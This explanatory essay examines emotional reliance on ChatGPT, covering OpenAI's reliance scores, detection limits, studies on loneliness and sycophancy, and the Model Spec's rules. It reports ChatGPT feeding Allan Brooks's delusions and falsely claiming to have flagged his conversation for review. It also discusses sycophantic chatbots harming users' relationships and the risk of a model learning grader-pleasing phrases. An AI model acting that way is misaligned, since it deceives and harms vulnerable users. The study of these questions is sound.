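The August scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an update to ChatGPT's models. Each score is for single replies, so a small difference between scores can grow over a conversation. If each reply fails independently, the chance that a 20-reply conversation contains no bad replies is 80% at a score of 0.989 (0.989²⁰) and 45% at 0.961. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would narrow the gap. OpenAI considered the two models comparable on reliance and saw no increase in bad answers when it tested the new one with real users.

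The same card contained OpenAI's first separate scores for users under 18, for whom it applies stricter rules on reliance. OpenAI trains the model not to take part in romantic role-play with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance for this group, and its predecessors scored between 0.927 and 0.944. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference.

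Reliance has been a weak point for ChatGPT's voice models. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports tests on difficult prompts from real conversations and on prompts the company generated. On the generated prompts, the new main voice model scored 0.91 on reliance, up from 0.72 for the old one. On the real prompts, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.82. The drop was not statistically significant, but 0.82 was the new model's lowest score in any of the six categories. OpenAI noted that real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories, and include users who keep trying to steer the model. An attached user's conversations might well have all of these features, so the lower score is probably the better guide to how the model treats such users.

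OpenAI reported further progress in September in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on reliance in the simulated conversations and in the tests for users under 18. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, performed about as well in the simulated conversations as the models they replaced.

### Counting rare conversations

OpenAI also estimated in its October 2025 post that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages "indicate potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the number of users at 1.2 million a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

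This estimate may include more people than OpenAI's description of reliance does. In the estimate, OpenAI mentions heightened attachment but not harm to the rest of the user's life, so the widow who chats about her garden might be counted. The estimate also covers only one week, so if different people show signs in different weeks, the total over a year would be well above 1.2 million.

The two percentages also suggest that OpenAI has little evidence about each person. If the average user sends 20 messages a week, the 0.15% of users who show signs of emotional reliance each send only about four messages containing those signs.

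Rare messages are hard to count, because even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when nearly everything it reads is harmless. Suppose OpenAI's estimate is right, so that 300 messages in every million show signs of reliance. A hypothetical detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It then flags 270 messages correctly and about 1,000 by mistake:

Share of flags that are right = 270 / (270 + 1,000) ≈ 21%

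Counting the flags would give about 1,270 per million messages, more than four times the true number. The detector would flag 1,000 per million even if no users were reliant on ChatGPT. For 90% of its flags to be correct, it could raise only 30 false alarms per million messages.

OpenAI's method must therefore either produce far fewer false alarms than this detector or correct for them, but the company didn't publish its error rates. It acknowledged the problem and compared it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The company wrote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. OpenAI called the figures its best current estimates and said they might change materially.

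If the grader raised false alarms at a steady rate, the 80% improvement would understate the true one. Suppose that bad answers to reliant users fell from 50 per million messages to 10, and that the grader raised 10 false alarms per million both before and after. OpenAI would measure a fall from 60 to 20, or 67%, when the true fall was 80%. But OpenAI trains and grades the model with the same guide, so the model might also learn phrases that the grader scores well without treating people any better, which would make progress look larger than it is.

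### Allan Brooks's transcripts

OpenAI can learn more from many flags on one user than from a single flag. Suppose the hypothetical detector checks whole conversations, 0.03% of which show reliance. A conversation flagged once has a 21% chance of showing reliance. If a second check also flags it, and the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's, the chance rises above 99%. In practice the mistakes wouldn't be independent, since a novelist writing dialogue for a lonely character, for example, might set off the detector every time.

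Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, examined a real case of this kind. In conversations over nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. It told him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, urged him to contact the US National Security Agency, and encouraged him to build a tractor beam. With Brooks's permission, Adler went through more than a million words of transcripts and ran OpenAI's published safety classifiers, which are programs that label messages by type. The classifiers repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

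Brooks's main problem was delusion, which OpenAI now tracks separately from reliance. His case is still relevant to how OpenAI measures reliance, because it suggests the company had classifiers that could have detected the problem from ChatGPT's replies, without judging his state of mind. But one case, chosen because it went badly, can't show how often those classifiers would flag harmless conversations.

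Brooks also asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It told him it had marked the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" on him. The team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him, and later suggested that he click thumbs-down on bad answers. Detecting such cases helps users only if OpenAI acts on them, and here it didn't act even on a direct complaint.

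OpenAI has since built a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it reported testing the safeguard on self-harm and violence, where the danger may not be clear from any single message. Emotional reliance can be just as hard to detect that way.

### Users who want to be left alone

Some people who are attached to ChatGPT object to OpenAI managing the relationship at all. A reader signing as Starling replied to Jang's essay that such users are "adults with agency" who know what they are doing, and that OpenAI should trust them. Another told the company that it had no right to interfere with their relationships, "real or imagined", or to decide their state of health. Both were objecting to Jang's plan, not to particular answers. But that October, Turley complained in his "Code Orange" message that the safer version wasn't connecting with users.

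Jang wanted ChatGPT to be clear about its limits "without coming across as cold", and she wrote that constant reminders that it is just a language model get old.

In OpenAI's sample answer to a user who says they prefer AIs to people, ChatGPT replies, "you deserve connection with others too." The right tone is hard to find because ChatGPT can't tell from that one remark who it is talking to. The reply might help a student who has begun to avoid her friends, but a housebound man who has outlived most of his friends might find it patronising, since he already knows that other people are good company.

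Better detection would be of limited help. If ChatGPT steered people toward friends and family whenever the hypothetical detector flagged a message, about four in five of those responses would be mistaken. An unneeded gentle question does little harm, but a lecture could annoy or hurt someone who had only said that they enjoyed the conversation.

The reliance scores don't count that kind of mistake. The grader checks for answers that OpenAI's policies disallow, so a model could get a perfect score by answering every fond message with advice to call a friend. OpenAI does measure excessive caution on safety topics in general, and reported that its GPT-6 models are less likely than earlier ones to refuse harmless requests or add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats". A similar test for reliance could use messages like the widow's, and ChatGPT would fail if it answered her news about the garden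 by telling her to see more people.

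## What studies show about the effects of chatbot use

OpenAI's reliance scores measure ChatGPT's answers, and an answer can score well without helping the person who reads it. To find out whether using a chatbot makes people better off, researchers have to question them, ideally before and after, and compare them with others who used a different chatbot or none. Several teams have done this since March 2025. They have mostly measured loneliness and contact with other people, since on all the main theories of well-being a lonelier user is usually worse off.

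### OpenAI's analysis of its own users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab jointly published two studies on March 21, 2025. In the first, OpenAI looked at how often people treat ChatGPT as a companion. Their joint summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025), refers to "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes about 36 million automated classifications of over 3 million conversations, so the larger figure seems to count classifications, not conversations.

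A language model labeled the conversations by answering questions about them, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user "honey" or "sweetie". Nobody at OpenAI read the conversations. The company compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with its heaviest voice users, defined as anyone who had ranked among the top 1,000 on at least one day. The heavy users' conversations contained more signs of emotion, but most of those signs came from a small part of the group. Among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, most rarely or never had conversations with a given sign. The top tenth had them regularly, and for a few people the sign appeared in more than half of their conversations.

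OpenAI also received 4,076 replies to a survey. Only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend, and the classifiers found more affection and support-seeking in their conversations. That suggests the classifiers detect real differences between users, although only about 400 people had both survey answers and enough English conversations to compare.

OpenAI followed the heavy users for up to three months. Most of them changed little, while small groups became either more or less emotional with ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in the users' lives had caused those changes. Their analysis is good evidence that emotional use is concentrated in a few people, but it can't show how that use affects them.

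### Four weeks of assigned use

The second study was a randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned two things at random:

- The version of ChatGPT, which was text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice.
- The kind of conversation. Some people got personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some got impersonal ones, such as how to budget, and the rest could talk about anything.

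Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from what the researchers assigned or from chance. The 981 people who completed the study answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of either the chatbot version or the kind of conversation.

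In the first reports, Phang and colleagues wrote that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users, once the researchers had adjusted for how long each person used ChatGPT. That adjustment gives up some of the benefit of random assignment, because people chose how long to chat, and the version they were assigned may have influenced that choice. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common combination was the engaging voice with no set topic. Voice and text users who chatted for the same length of time may therefore be different sorts of people.

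The trial could also have missed a small effect. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. About two-thirds of people usually fall within one standard deviation of the average. For a simple comparison of two groups, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

Smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 / people per group)

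With about 327 people for each version of ChatGPT, the study could reliably detect only effects of 0.22 standard deviations or more. Adjusting for people's starting scores would lower this threshold somewhat, but an effect of 0.1 could easily have gone undetected.

Most participants used ChatGPT for close to the required total of 140 minutes, but a few chose to use it for much longer. Whichever version they had, people who used it more were lonelier, less social and more dependent on it at the end of the month, and their use was more problematic. The correlation between time spent and change in contact with other people over the month was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

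This correlation can't show that ChatGPT made anyone lonelier. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week of the trial. The break-up may lead him both to talk to ChatGPT more and to see fewer people. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how social people were at the start, but that doesn't account for later events like this. People who had less contact with others at the start also used ChatGPT slightly more, so part of the link may exist because isolated people use it more.

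On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks but also socialised less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there is no way to tell whether the same would have happened without it. Phang and colleagues said this was something they would change. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 61% did not complete the study, and people who keep up a daily chatbot task for a month may respond to it differently from those who give up.

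### Two weeks without AI assistants

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid people to stop using AI assistants. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The control group gave up AI for a day so that both groups would feel they were in the same sort of study.

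The table gives the main results as the difference between the two groups in standard deviations (β). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if abstaining had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break (β) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
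| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Time spent socialising (daily reports) | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working (daily reports) | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.016 |

The average increase in time spent socialising wasn't significant, but the gap between the groups widened significantly as the days went by. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or broader psychological well-being.

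These effects are small. A person of median loneliness who improved by 0.10 standard deviations would then be lonelier than 46% of the population, and one who improved by 0.16 would be lonelier than about 43%. The estimate of 0.10 is also imprecise, since its p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, and when a study finds an effect much smaller than the one it was designed to detect, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

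A small average effect can still include large changes for some people. If one person in ten became less lonely by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would also be 0.10. When Zhao and colleagues asked the people who had stopped for two weeks how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement, 42.3% described little or no change, and 8.8% described a worse or mixed result.

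The result is surprising because few of these people had been using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. About 8% of answers mentioned turning to people for something participants would otherwise have sought from AI. Some participants said they had asked family members for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues during the break. A freelancer who can't ask ChatGPT about deducting her home office might phone a friend who did it last year, and they might then talk about something else for half an hour.

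If that is what happened, even a perfect answer reduces social contact. The freelancer who gets her answer in two minutes has done what she came for, as OpenAI wants, but she hasn't called her friend, and a better answer wouldn't change that. She and her friend may both prefer this to a phone call.

Abstention can't isolate which part of using AI made the difference. It removes flattery, late-night chats, quick answers and time at a screen all at once. The participants also knew what they had given up, and some may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. Several other features of the study limit what follows from it:

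- Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend on it for their work, or are very attached to it, would often have refused.
- People in the two-week group could earn $80 for abstaining, compared with $5.71 in the control group.
- In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, but only 74% of the control group did. If the controls who left were less lonely than those who stayed, the break would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the uneven dropout in a separate analysis and got similar estimates.
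- About a fifth of the people who finished the two-week condition broke the rules at some point, so a full break might have had a larger effect.

OpenAI funded part of the participants' compensation through a research grant. Zhao and colleagues say that they chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the grant and that the company had no role in the work.

### Flattering advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examined sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update, which neither the trial nor the deactivation experiment had tested. The researchers first gave 11 language models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every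 post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people described a real quarrel from their past to a chatbot and discussed it for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were, on a seven-point scale, among people who got approving replies.

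| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label changed these effects significantly. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. So OpenAI probably couldn't solve the problem by making ChatGPT sound colder or reminding users that it is a machine.

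Participants also preferred the approving answers, rating their quality about 9 to 15% higher and, in the live chat, saying they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. An approving answer about a quarrel could therefore lead to more thumbs-ups and return visits while making a reconciliation less likely. OpenAI has used data on both thumbs-ups and return visits to choose between models.

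The experiments show less clearly how much of the effect comes from flattery, because the approving chatbot was compared with a disapproving one rather than a neutral one. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Cheng and colleagues wrote that, for the live chat, they told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap between the groups may have arisen because the disapproving chatbot talked people into apologising. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as approval.

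It is also hard to know who was right in the quarrels people discussed in the live chats. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to recall ambiguous quarrels, so some had probably behaved reasonably. A woman who stops blaming herself for a row her brother started has not clearly been harmed. The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined quarrels, where a crowd had already judged the person to be in the wrong, but participants had less at stake in those. In all three experiments, the researchers measured people's intentions after a single exchange, not their later behaviour.

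### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Two of the same researchers worked on a longer study that did include a neutral chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

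People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent no less time with other people. They also became more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot, which narrowed the gap between it and their close friends and family by 0.37 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations.

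Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People who used the neutral chatbot rated the people in their lives 0.56 points higher than the chatbot on how well they felt understood. Among those who used the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points. Statistically, this narrowing accounted for about 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. A friend who listens to a complaint may be tired or take the other person's side, and that could be more disappointing after three weeks of instant sympathy.

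This account is plausible, but the measure of social satisfaction was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not predicted a result for it in advance. Mediation analysis, which examines how a cause leads to its effect, is also weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, because how well understood people felt was not randomly assigned.

The same paper also reports a separate experiment with 1,099 people. One conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a quarrel more, or make them less willing to see that person's point of view, than a conversation with a neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so both sets of results could be right. But the new results fit the suspicion that disapproval from the rival chatbot produced part of the earlier effect.

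Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who wanted objective advice leaned towards the challenging one. A sizeable minority did not want the flattery, so a company that trained one model on the majority's preference would serve that minority badly too.

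### Chatbots as company for lonely people

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three co-authors found that AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, make people less lonely. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of a talk by De Freitas, the companions eased loneliness as much as interacting with a person did, and more than other common technologies. The team found this in longitudinal research as well as at a single point in time.

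The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which, every day for two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. According to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, the researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a convenient result.

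The two findings may concern different effects, since a chatbot might comfort someone for an evening without changing how lonely she feels over two weeks. New students are also an unusual group, because the stranger they talk to lives nearby, is probably looking for friends too, and could become one. A retired man who can't leave his house may have no such stranger to talk to, so the comparison with a journal is more relevant to him than the comparison with a classmate.

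Studies that follow people who already use AI companions tend to find worse effects. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yutong Zhang and others, in which sustained AI companionship predicted less interaction with people and, through that, lower well-being. They caution that observational evidence is hard to interpret because people who turn to a chatbot for company may already differ from everyone else. They apply this caution to work that includes a 2026 study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn on whether AI companionship predicts loneliness or the reverse. They also report that a 2025 longitudinal study by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues found little evidence of change in psychological well-being, as did their own study.

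### How much life advice ChatGPT gives

How much these results matter for OpenAI depends partly on how many people ask ChatGPT about their lives. On November 29, 2026, The New York Times described an internal OpenAI document that an employee had shared with it. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, relayed that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, and that nearly half of those concern relationships or other interpersonal problems.

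That would make roughly 7% of all conversations interpersonal. An earlier analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, which Zhao and colleagues cite, found that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier analysis counted messages rather than conversations and had a large separate category for practical guidance, which might have included questions such as how to word a text to an ex-husband.

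OpenAI's model behaviour team reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice and found three faults. It could escalate a user's emotions, start analysing before it had enough context, and give definite answers to unanswerable questions, such as "Will he love me again?" Someone who grades answers only for sycophancy could miss all three. For example, a chatbot that tells a woman her husband is certain to leave her has no basis for the claim and may well make her feel worse, but it is not flattering her or agreeing with her.

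The faults the team described are nearly the opposite of what OpenAI wants when a user asks whether to leave her boyfriend. The company told the Times that it was working with mental health experts to test how new models handle difficult relationship questions.

The Times also found people who seem to benefit from such conversations. One couple in their forties use ChatGPT as a mediator when an argument gets heated, because it slows them down. In the experiments on quarrels, only one side talked to the chatbot.

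### Where the findings agree and clash

Researchers agree most clearly that how much people like a chatbot is a poor guide to how it affects their relationships. Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues both found that people preferred the sycophantic version and that it had some unwelcome effect. Researchers also agree that effects on general well-being over a few weeks are too small to detect, or absent. The effects they have found over weeks of use are on people's social lives and amount to about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

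Findings on the amount of use are mixed. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, people who spent more time using ChatGPT had worse outcomes. But Zhao and colleagues found that a break helped light and heavy daily users about equally, and helped people more if they had had their accounts longer. Perhaps habits such as asking ChatGPT before asking a colleague take many months to form, and matter more than minutes per day. Or heavy use may mostly be a sign of problems that began elsewhere, in which case heavy users would benefit no more than others from a break.

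Findings also differ on time spent with other people. It rose when participants gave up AI but did not change when others switched from a neutral chatbot to a sycophantic one. These results are compatible because the second group still had a chatbot to turn to. Together, they suggest that having an assistant at all affects how often people talk to each other, while the assistant's manner affects how much they enjoy those conversations. OpenAI can change ChatGPT's manner with an update, but it can't do much about the effect of having an assistant without making ChatGPT less useful.

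### Outcomes OpenAI could track

OpenAI could follow up with some of the users in its A/B tests after a few weeks and ask how lonely they feel and how many people they have talked to. By the formula above, it would need about 1,570 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. A study of that size is expensive for an academic team, but it would involve only a tiny share of ChatGPT's users.

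General mood is a poor measure of a chatbot's effects. It barely changed even when people gave up AI altogether, so a company that tracked only mood could report for years that its product was harmless even if it wasn't. Satisfaction with friends and family is a better measure, because it has changed when a chatbot's manner changed. When users ask for advice about a quarrel, OpenAI could ask them a week later whether they had spoken to the other person and how it went. The published experiments measured only what people intended to do. The answers would still need interpretation, since some people are right not to make up. Time spent is easy to record and may help identify people worth asking, but it doesn't show that they are worse off.

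Harm to a small group would be much harder to find. If a new version made 1% of users lonelier by one standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, average loneliness would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations, and OpenAI would need about 157,000 people per group to detect the change. Looking separately at users who already show signs of attachment could help, because the average effect among them would be larger. Phang and colleagues likewise urged researchers to study the heaviest users as well as averages.

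They also argued that people should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and opt in to them. This is reasonable, though volunteers may be less troubled than the users OpenAI most needs to hear from. But the rule is hard to apply to a company that tests new personalities on its users anyway. Users in the April 2025 A/B test got a sycophantic model whether or not anyone asked about their well-being afterwards.

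## What the Model Spec asks of the models

In the Model Spec, OpenAI sets out how its models should treat someone who wants praise, company or advice about a break-up. The first draft, from May 2024, combined documentation that the company already used with newer research and expert advice, according to *Introducing the Model Spec*. OpenAI added a rule on companionship in October 2025 and reorganised the whole document on October 29, 2026.

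### Authority levels

A model often gets instructions that conflict. OpenAI therefore gives every rule in the Spec, and every message in a conversation, an authority level, and the higher level wins. The October 27, 2025 edition has five:

| Level | Where it comes from | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nobody in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages to the model | OpenAI |
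| Developer | A business that builds on the model, or a default in the Spec | OpenAI; developers can also change the defaults |
| User | The person chatting, or a default in the Spec | Users and developers, if they do so explicitly |
| Guideline | A default in the Spec | Users and developers, even by implication |

Suppose a developer builds a companion app on one of OpenAI's models and instructs the model to praise every poem that users share and to tell users that the app is the only friend they need. The rule against sycophancy is a user-level default, so the developer's instruction overrides it and the model should praise the poems. The rule on real-world ties is at root level, so the model should ignore the instruction about friends. If a user then writes in slang, the model can drop its professional tone without being told to, because that tone is only a guideline.

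Authority levels determine how a model should respond to people's instructions, but not what OpenAI should do when making a model safer loses it users. No one in the conversation can override a root-level rule, but OpenAI can rewrite it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a newsletter post comparing the last two editions, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the October 2026 rewrite moved the rule on controlling side effects, such as accidentally deleting a user's files, from root to user level.

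### Flattery and delusion

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o broke the Model Spec's existing rule against sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that users and developers could override most of the Spec, but a default still applies when nobody overrides it, so the rule should have applied in ordinary conversations where nobody had asked for flattery.

Under the October 2025 version of the rule, a model should be useful and shouldn't flatter people or always take their side. The facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. On matters of judgement, the model should give constructive feedback and not act like "a sponge that doles out praise". In OpenAI's example, a user shares a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room. A good answer praises its specific details, suggests adding a sensory one, and mentions that the poem doesn't follow the traditional syllable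 pattern. An answer that only praises the poem breaks the rule. OpenAI also ruled out white lies. If a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, the model shouldn't assure him that she will.

These examples are milder than what went wrong in April, when GPT-4o also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A separate root-level section of the October edition covers some of this behaviour. A model should acknowledge what a user feels without endorsing an ungrounded belief that could lead to distress. In one example, a user thinks newscasters can read his thoughts. In another, a user has gone two nights without sleep, feels close to "universal truths", and wants a flight to Iceland the next day. The model should suggest that the user rest and talk to someone they trust before it looks up flights.

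OpenAI gave its strictest protection to users who may be losing touch with reality, and a weaker default to everyone else. This is reasonable, since a man about to pitch his business can tell ChatGPT that he wants only encouragement for the next hour, and the model can give it. But a developer can also switch the default off for users who don't know about it. OpenAI accepts this for its similar rule on objectivity, though it notes that some deliberate deception breaks its usage policies.

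OpenAI holds itself to a stricter standard in ChatGPT, where it has committed in the Spec never to let customisation or personalisation override any principle above guideline level. So neither a personality setting nor memory should make ChatGPT sycophantic. This promise is hard to keep because giving a model a profile of the user tends to make it more sycophantic.

### Real-world ties

The October 2025 edition also contained a new root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". Under this section, a model may not engage a user in any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The model also should not escalate emotional closeness by flirting unprompted or becoming too familiar.

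OpenAI illustrated the rule with four conversations:

- A user says he is developing romantic feelings for the model. It can answer warmly that this is fine if the feelings don't make him withdraw from the rest of his life. It should not reply that it sees him as other people never could.
- A user wants to stop talking to all her friends because they never understand her. The model can sympathise, but should ask whether she has told them how she feels. It should not suggest that she rely on it instead.
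- A user wonders whether to break up with her boyfriend. The model should help her think and leave the decision to her.
- A user feels lonely tonight. The model can offer to talk, but shouldn't say that it wishes it could hold him.

A root-level rule protects people even if they don't want it to. ChatGPT should not agree to an exclusive romance, even with an adult who asks for one and understands what ChatGPT is. Some users who are attached to ChatGPT would object, as they did when OpenAI described its plans for these relationships.

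The rule depends on how ChatGPT affects a user's relationships, but its four examples deal only with wording. A reviewer can easily see that "I see you like they never could" breaks the rule. It is much harder to tell whether months of pleasant conversation have weakened someone's desire for company. A model could match all four examples and still undermine the friendships of the man who talks to ChatGPT about football every night.

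Taken literally, the rule may also cover more than OpenAI intended. In the three-week experiment, people who used a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world interactions than people who used a neutral one, even though no romance was involved. If ordinary agreeableness has that effect, it arguably breaks a root-level rule, even though the rule against sycophancy is only a user-level default. The published examples don't address this case.

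### Revenue and time on site

Another root-level section, "No other objectives", limits a model to goals that follow from the Spec and from the instructions it receives. The October 2025 edition names several goals a model must not adopt, including "revenue or upsell" for OpenAI, avoiding shutdown, and enforcing the law on its own initiative. In one example, a user on the free plan says money is tight and he mostly needs help with emails and quick coding questions. The model should compare the plans and tell him the free one may still suit him, and it breaks the rule if it tells him he should definitely upgrade.

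Time on site isn't on that list, but the list is open-ended. A model that tried to keep someone chatting for the sake of it would still break the rule, because it would be pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

In an essay on March 25, 2026, OpenAI described the same section as a commitment about its intention to optimise answers for user benefit and not "non-beneficial time-on-site". Either OpenAI added wording about time in the five months between the October edition and the essay, or it was interpreting the open-ended list. In those months OpenAI also promised in its advertising principles not to optimise for time spent.

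The March description matters because it concerns what OpenAI does. OpenAI could train two versions of ChatGPT, neither with the goal of bringing people back. If one flatters more and people return to it more often, OpenAI might release that one. The company would then have selected for engagement even though the model never pursued it. OpenAI can rule this out only with a promise about its own decisions. The essay does call the section one of several public commitments that extend to "training intent and deployment constraints".

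| What happens | Rule for the model | Commitment described in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT pushes a subscription the user doesn't need | Broken | Broken if OpenAI trained it to raise revenue |
| OpenAI rewards answers that prolong pointless chats | Not covered | Broken |
| OpenAI releases the version with the best return rate | Not covered | Unclear |
| The app sends a notification asking the user to come back | Not covered | Not covered |
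| ChatGPT gives an honest answer that does no good | Kept | Kept |

The third case is unclear because a return rate doesn't measure time. The word "non-beneficial" is also open to interpretation. There is a good reason to include it, since two hours of practising Spanish may be time well spent, and a ban on rewarding any long session would discourage useful ones. But OpenAI then has to decide which time is beneficial. The company has argued that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. If it accepts their return as proof of benefit, the commitment excludes very little.

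The Model Spec doesn't cover notifications because, as OpenAI wrote in the essay, it describes the model and "not the entire product". The product also includes memory, custom instructions and monitoring. Some protections for users are outside the Spec for the same reason. For example, ChatGPT has a reminder that asks people whether they want a break, and if OpenAI removed it, the model could still follow every rule in the Spec.

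A few smaller rules in the October 2025 edition affect how long people chat, though not all in the same direction. A model should ask questions that help it tailor a conversation to the user, "not merely to keep the conversation going". It should also avoid wrapping up before the user has signalled the end. When someone only says thank you, "Anything else I can help you with?" is a good reply and "Talk to you later!" is a bad one. In conversations about mental health, the model should never change the subject or quit. Each rule makes sense in a single conversation, but none gives the model a reason to mention that someone has chatted with it a hundred evenings in a row.

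### Whether a model should pursue the user's good

A model can obey a ban on pursuing engagement without leaving users better off, but OpenAI is wary of giving its models a mission to benefit people. It wrote in March that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue on their own. Under the Spec, a model may consider that goal when it interprets a rule, but it should never act directly to benefit humanity unless someone instructs it to. OpenAI's reasons are that it values people's autonomy and doesn't want to impose its own view of the good on everyone.

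Because a model usually knows little about a user's life, the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec sets firm limits on what a model may do for a user's own good. A model helping a user through a difficult situation with a colleague can suggest what to say but must not message the colleague itself. When a user has agreed on the scope of a task, the model must stay within it even if going further seems to be in the user's best interest. In OpenAI's example of a stranger lingering outside the user's house at night, the model should tell the user to call the emergency services rather than contact the police itself.

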